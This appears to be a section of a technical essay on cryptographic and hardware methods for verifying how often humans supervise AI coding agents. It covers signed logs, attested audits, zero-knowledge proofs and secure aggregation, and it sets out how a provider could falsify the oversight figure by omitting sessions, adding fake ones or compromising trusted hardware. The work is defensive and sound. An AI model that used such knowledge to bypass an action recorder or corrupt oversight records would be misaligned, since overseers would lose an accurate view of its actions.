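The most important gap for an oversight claim is that the access policy fixes the privacy settings but not the question the model answers. Google can change the prompt freely because the noise protects users whatever the question is. That is reasonable for a system meant to prove privacy, but a company using it to prove a supervision rate could try ten wordings and publish the most flattering result with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the policy would also have to specify the exact model, the prompt and the rule for calculating the rate.

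### Audits with secret data

Trusted hardware can also let two parties run a test without showing each other their secrets. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had a model provider load an encrypted model and an auditor load an encrypted test into the same protected environment. The hardware ran the test and signed a statement linking the model, the test and the score. They tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks.

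The same arrangement could measure how often a provider's classifier reports human involvement where there was none. The auditor would supply sessions it had already labelled. The provider would never see these sessions, so it could not tune the classifier to them.

Zero-knowledge proofs can certify a classifier's answers without trusted hardware, but producing them takes far more computation than the classification itself. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) proved whole answers from a version of Gemma 3 with only 270 million parameters. Their system proved about 86 tokens a minute, and each proof took at most 3.7 seconds to check. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026)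 still described such proofs as infeasible for large models.

The company Attestable then reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a much larger model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of August 12, outsiders could not rerun the benchmark and the company had not disclosed its proof system. A provider could hardly convince a sceptic with this method until others can examine it.

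The table applies these speeds to 1,000 sessions of 10,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. This assumes a constant time per token, which is optimistic for long sessions. The models and machines differ, so the comparison is only rough.

| Method | Model | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU, no proof | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 hours |
| Trusted hardware without a GPU | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | 63 days |
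| Zero-knowledge proof, DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | 81 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof, zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 45 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof, Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 2 days |

Trusted hardware looks slow here mainly because Schnabl and colleagues ran the model without a GPU. Their setup cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, so the whole 10-million-token job would cost about $580 instead of $12. They expect a version on protected GPUs to cost as little as five times the ordinary GPU price.

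A provider could prove a random sample of its classifications instead of all of them. It could publish the root of its log and then let a public lottery draw choose 1,000 sessions, so that it could not pick favourable ones. At a rate of 75 percent, the margin of error would be about 2.7 points. Zero-knowledge proofs suit occasional checks like this better than continuous monitoring. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that audits on demand are the right setting for them.

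### Adding up counts on separate servers

Simple counts do not require a language model or a central collection of records. With secure aggregation, each user's software splits its count into random-looking shares and sends them to servers run by different organisations.

Suppose the developer's software wants to report a 1, meaning that she made the decision on a command, and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000. It picks a random number, say 638, for server A and sends 363 to server B. Neither number reveals anything alone, but together they make 1,001, which is 1 modulo 1,000. Each server adds up the shares it receives from everyone, and the two totals combine to give the number of human decisions. (A real system uses a much larger modulus, so that the total does not wrap around.)

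A malicious user could try to report 500 when only 0 or 1 is allowed. Prio, a method from 2017, lets the servers check that a hidden value is within the permitted range. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a modern version. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is building a complete protocol around such methods. The protocol's specification, *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), reached its twentieth draft in October and is not yet a standard.

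The protocol keeps individual reports private if at least one of the two servers is honest. The total is only guaranteed to be correct if both are honest, because either server can leave out reports or change its total by any amount. This is a serious weakness for an oversight figure, because a provider that runs one of the servers could falsify the rate even if it could not read individual users' reports. Two organisations with no stake in the result should therefore run the servers.

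Google now combines secure aggregation with trusted hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) explains that researchers keep finding flaws in trusted hardware, so the cryptography should protect individual data even if the hardware fails. In this design, a phone sends a single message and does not have to stay online. Google plans to use it to measure how well Android's SafetyCore detects unwanted content.

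### Events that never reach the log

A Merkle tree can prove that a record is in the log, but not that the log contains every record. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no record to check. They suggest running the software that carries out tool calls inside trusted hardware. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a related design, in which an attested program handles everything that enters and leaves an agent, including tool calls where necessary. The program provides an attestation with each response. It could also record permission decisions, but not commands that the agent ran by another route.

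Users with receipts can check for omissions themselves. In Beshane's prototype, the system returns a signed receipt for each decision, and a user can later demand proof that the matching record is in the log. If the provider cannot supply that proof, the receipt is evidence against it. Waiting until the record was on disk raised the typical delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, which is a large delay for a busy server but too short for a person clicking a button to notice.

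If the provider leaves out a share q of sessions and users check n of them, the chance of finding at least one omission is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With 5 percent of sessions missing and 60 checks, this gives 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- Every session produces a receipt, including those that the provider later leaves out.
- The provider publishes the root before it can learn which sessions users will check.
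- The 60 sessions are an independent random sample of all sessions.
- Users report failed checks to someone who can investigate them.

The third assumption is the most likely to fail. Careful users are more likely to check their sessions, and a provider that wants to raise its reported supervision rate would leave out careless users' sessions. If only 1 percent of careful users' sessions were missing, 60 checks of those sessions would find an omission 45 percent of the time. An auditor should therefore choose sessions at random and ask their users to check them.

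If all 60 checks succeed, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of sessions are missing. If the rate in the log is 75 percent, the true rate would then be between about 71 and 76 percent, depending on what happened in the missing sessions.

Sixty checks are far too few to support a claim about rare events. If one session in 1,000 contained an unsupervised irreversible action and the provider deleted only those sessions, 60 checks would have about a 6 percent chance of finding an omission. A 95 percent chance would take about 3,000 checks. Independent software could run that many automatically, or the auditor could sample only receipts for irreversible commands.

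### False figures with valid proofs

A provider could also raise its rate by adding fake sessions. Suppose people supervised 70 percent of the million real sessions in a log. Adding 200,000 fake supervised sessions would raise the rate to 75 percent. Every signature would still be valid, because the provider can create as many keys as it likes, and every real user would still find her session in the log. Geoghegan and colleagues call this "stats poisoning" and suggest requiring users to prove their identity and limiting how many reports each can send. An auditor could also draw records from the log and ask for evidence that a real customer was behind each one.

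A proof also certifies a classifier's answers whether or not the classifier is accurate. In the earlier audit example, it would certify the classifier's figure of 75 percent, not the corrected 68 percent.

Attestations can be false if someone compromises the hardware. In October 2025, researchers disclosed the TEE.fail attack, which reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost under $1,000 and that the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. Those keys also let them defeat the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. A company with a signing key could run any program and present an attestation for the agreed one. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix.

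*TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that attacks of this kind require physical access to the machine, so guarded data centres are better protected. That protection works against outsiders, but a provider that owns its data centre has physical access to the machines used to check its figures. An independent company should therefore run the machines, and the attestation should identify whose machine produced it.

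### Which tools are ready

The table shows how each tool on its own deals with the main threats to a published supervision rate.

| Threat | Signed log with a published root | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes old records | Detects it | No protection for stored records | Detects it if tied to a published root | No protection |
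| The provider leaves out events | Detects it if users check receipts | Helps if the recorder runs inside it | No protection | No protection |
| The provider miscalculates the rate | No protection | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if both servers are honest |
| The provider reads private records | No protection | Prevents it unless the hardware fails | No protection | Prevents it if one server is honest |
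| Fake users | No protection | No protection | No protection | Limits only the size of each report |
| A poor classifier | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| People approve without reading | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |

Providers could deploy signed logs, published roots and receipts now, since the methods are old and need almost no computation per event. Trusted hardware is ready to run counting programs and small classifiers, as Google's system shows, and protected GPUs make larger classifiers practical. Secure aggregation is ready for simple counts. Google has used two generations of it at scale, although the shared internet standard is unfinished. Zero-knowledge proofs are practical for sums over committed records and for small classifiers run on a sample of sessions, but not yet for a frontier model run on every session.

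A provider of coding agents could start with permission decisions, because its software already records whether a user or a setting allowed each action. It could give users receipts for these decisions and publish a root daily, without a language model reading any sessions.
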